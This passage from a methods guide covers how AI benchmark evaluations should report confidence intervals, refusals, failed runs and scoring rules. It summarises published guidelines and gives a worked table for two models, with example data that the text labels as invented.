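Guidelines agree that authors should report intervals but differ on what they should report about missing answers. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) reproduces a conference checklist that asks authors for error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests, at least for their main claims. It also asks them to state which source of variation the bars capture, how the bars were calculated, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. The checklist warns against symmetric bars that extend beyond the possible range, as the textbook interval does for 98 right answers out of 100. These points concern chance variation, so an author could satisfy all of them and still drop ten failed runs without mentioning it.

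*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), goes further by telling evaluators to report limitations and potential sources of error along with uncertainty, but it leaves the details to them.

Madeyski and colleagues give the most specific guidance. In recommendation R6, they ask researchers to measure how consistent a model's outputs are, report how often it returns nothing or something invalid, and state the rule for scoring such cases. Their checklist for journal editors also includes the suspected cause of empty or invalid outputs. Other recommendations cover the full counts for every model (R4), confidence intervals and the method used to compute them (R5), and the prompts, seeds, code and data (R7).

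In literature screening, an abstract that the model can't classify goes to a human reviewer, so Madeyski and colleagues count it as included. No one reviews B's blank answers, so the rule for A and B is different.

### A reporting table for A and B

An evaluator can disclose everything a reader needs in one table and a separate file of per-item results. The file can list items by identifier alone, so the questions of a private benchmark can stay private.

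The whole example is invented, including the seed, benchmark size and run settings below. The table assumes that each question has ten options and that the evaluator could neither find the cause of B's failed runs nor repeat them.

| Entry | Models A and B |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Version 2, with 10,000 eligible items and no exclusions |
| Item list | 100 items drawn at random without repeats, seed 2417, identifiers in a public file |
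| Runs | One per item and model, with the same prompt, a limit of 32,000 tokens and no fallback model |
| A's responses | 71 right, 27 wrong, 2 refused, 0 abstentions, 0 cut off, 0 unreadable, 0 failed runs |
| B's responses | 62 right, 28 wrong, 6 refused, 0 abstentions, 0 cut off, 0 unreadable, 4 failed runs of unknown cause |
| Item by item | Both right on 55, only A on 16, only B on 7, neither on 22 |
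| **Main rule, chosen in advance:** every non-answer is wrong | 71/100 against 62/100, gap 9.0 points |
| Paired 95% interval for the main gap | −0.4 to 18.1 points (Agresti-Min), mid-p value 0.064 |
| Worst-case bounds for the failed runs | Gap between 5 and 9 points |
| Refusals dropped from each model's own denominator | 71/98 against 62/94, gap 6.5 points |
| Refusals dropped for both models | 67/92 against 62/92, gap 5.4 points |
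| All non-answers dropped from each model's own denominator | 71/98 against 62/90, gap 3.6 points |
| All non-answers dropped for both models | 64/88 against 62/88, gap 2.3 points |
| Refusals earn chance credit | 71.2/100 against 62.6/100, gap 8.6 points |
| Each wrong answer costs one point | 44/100 against 34/100, gap 10.0 points |
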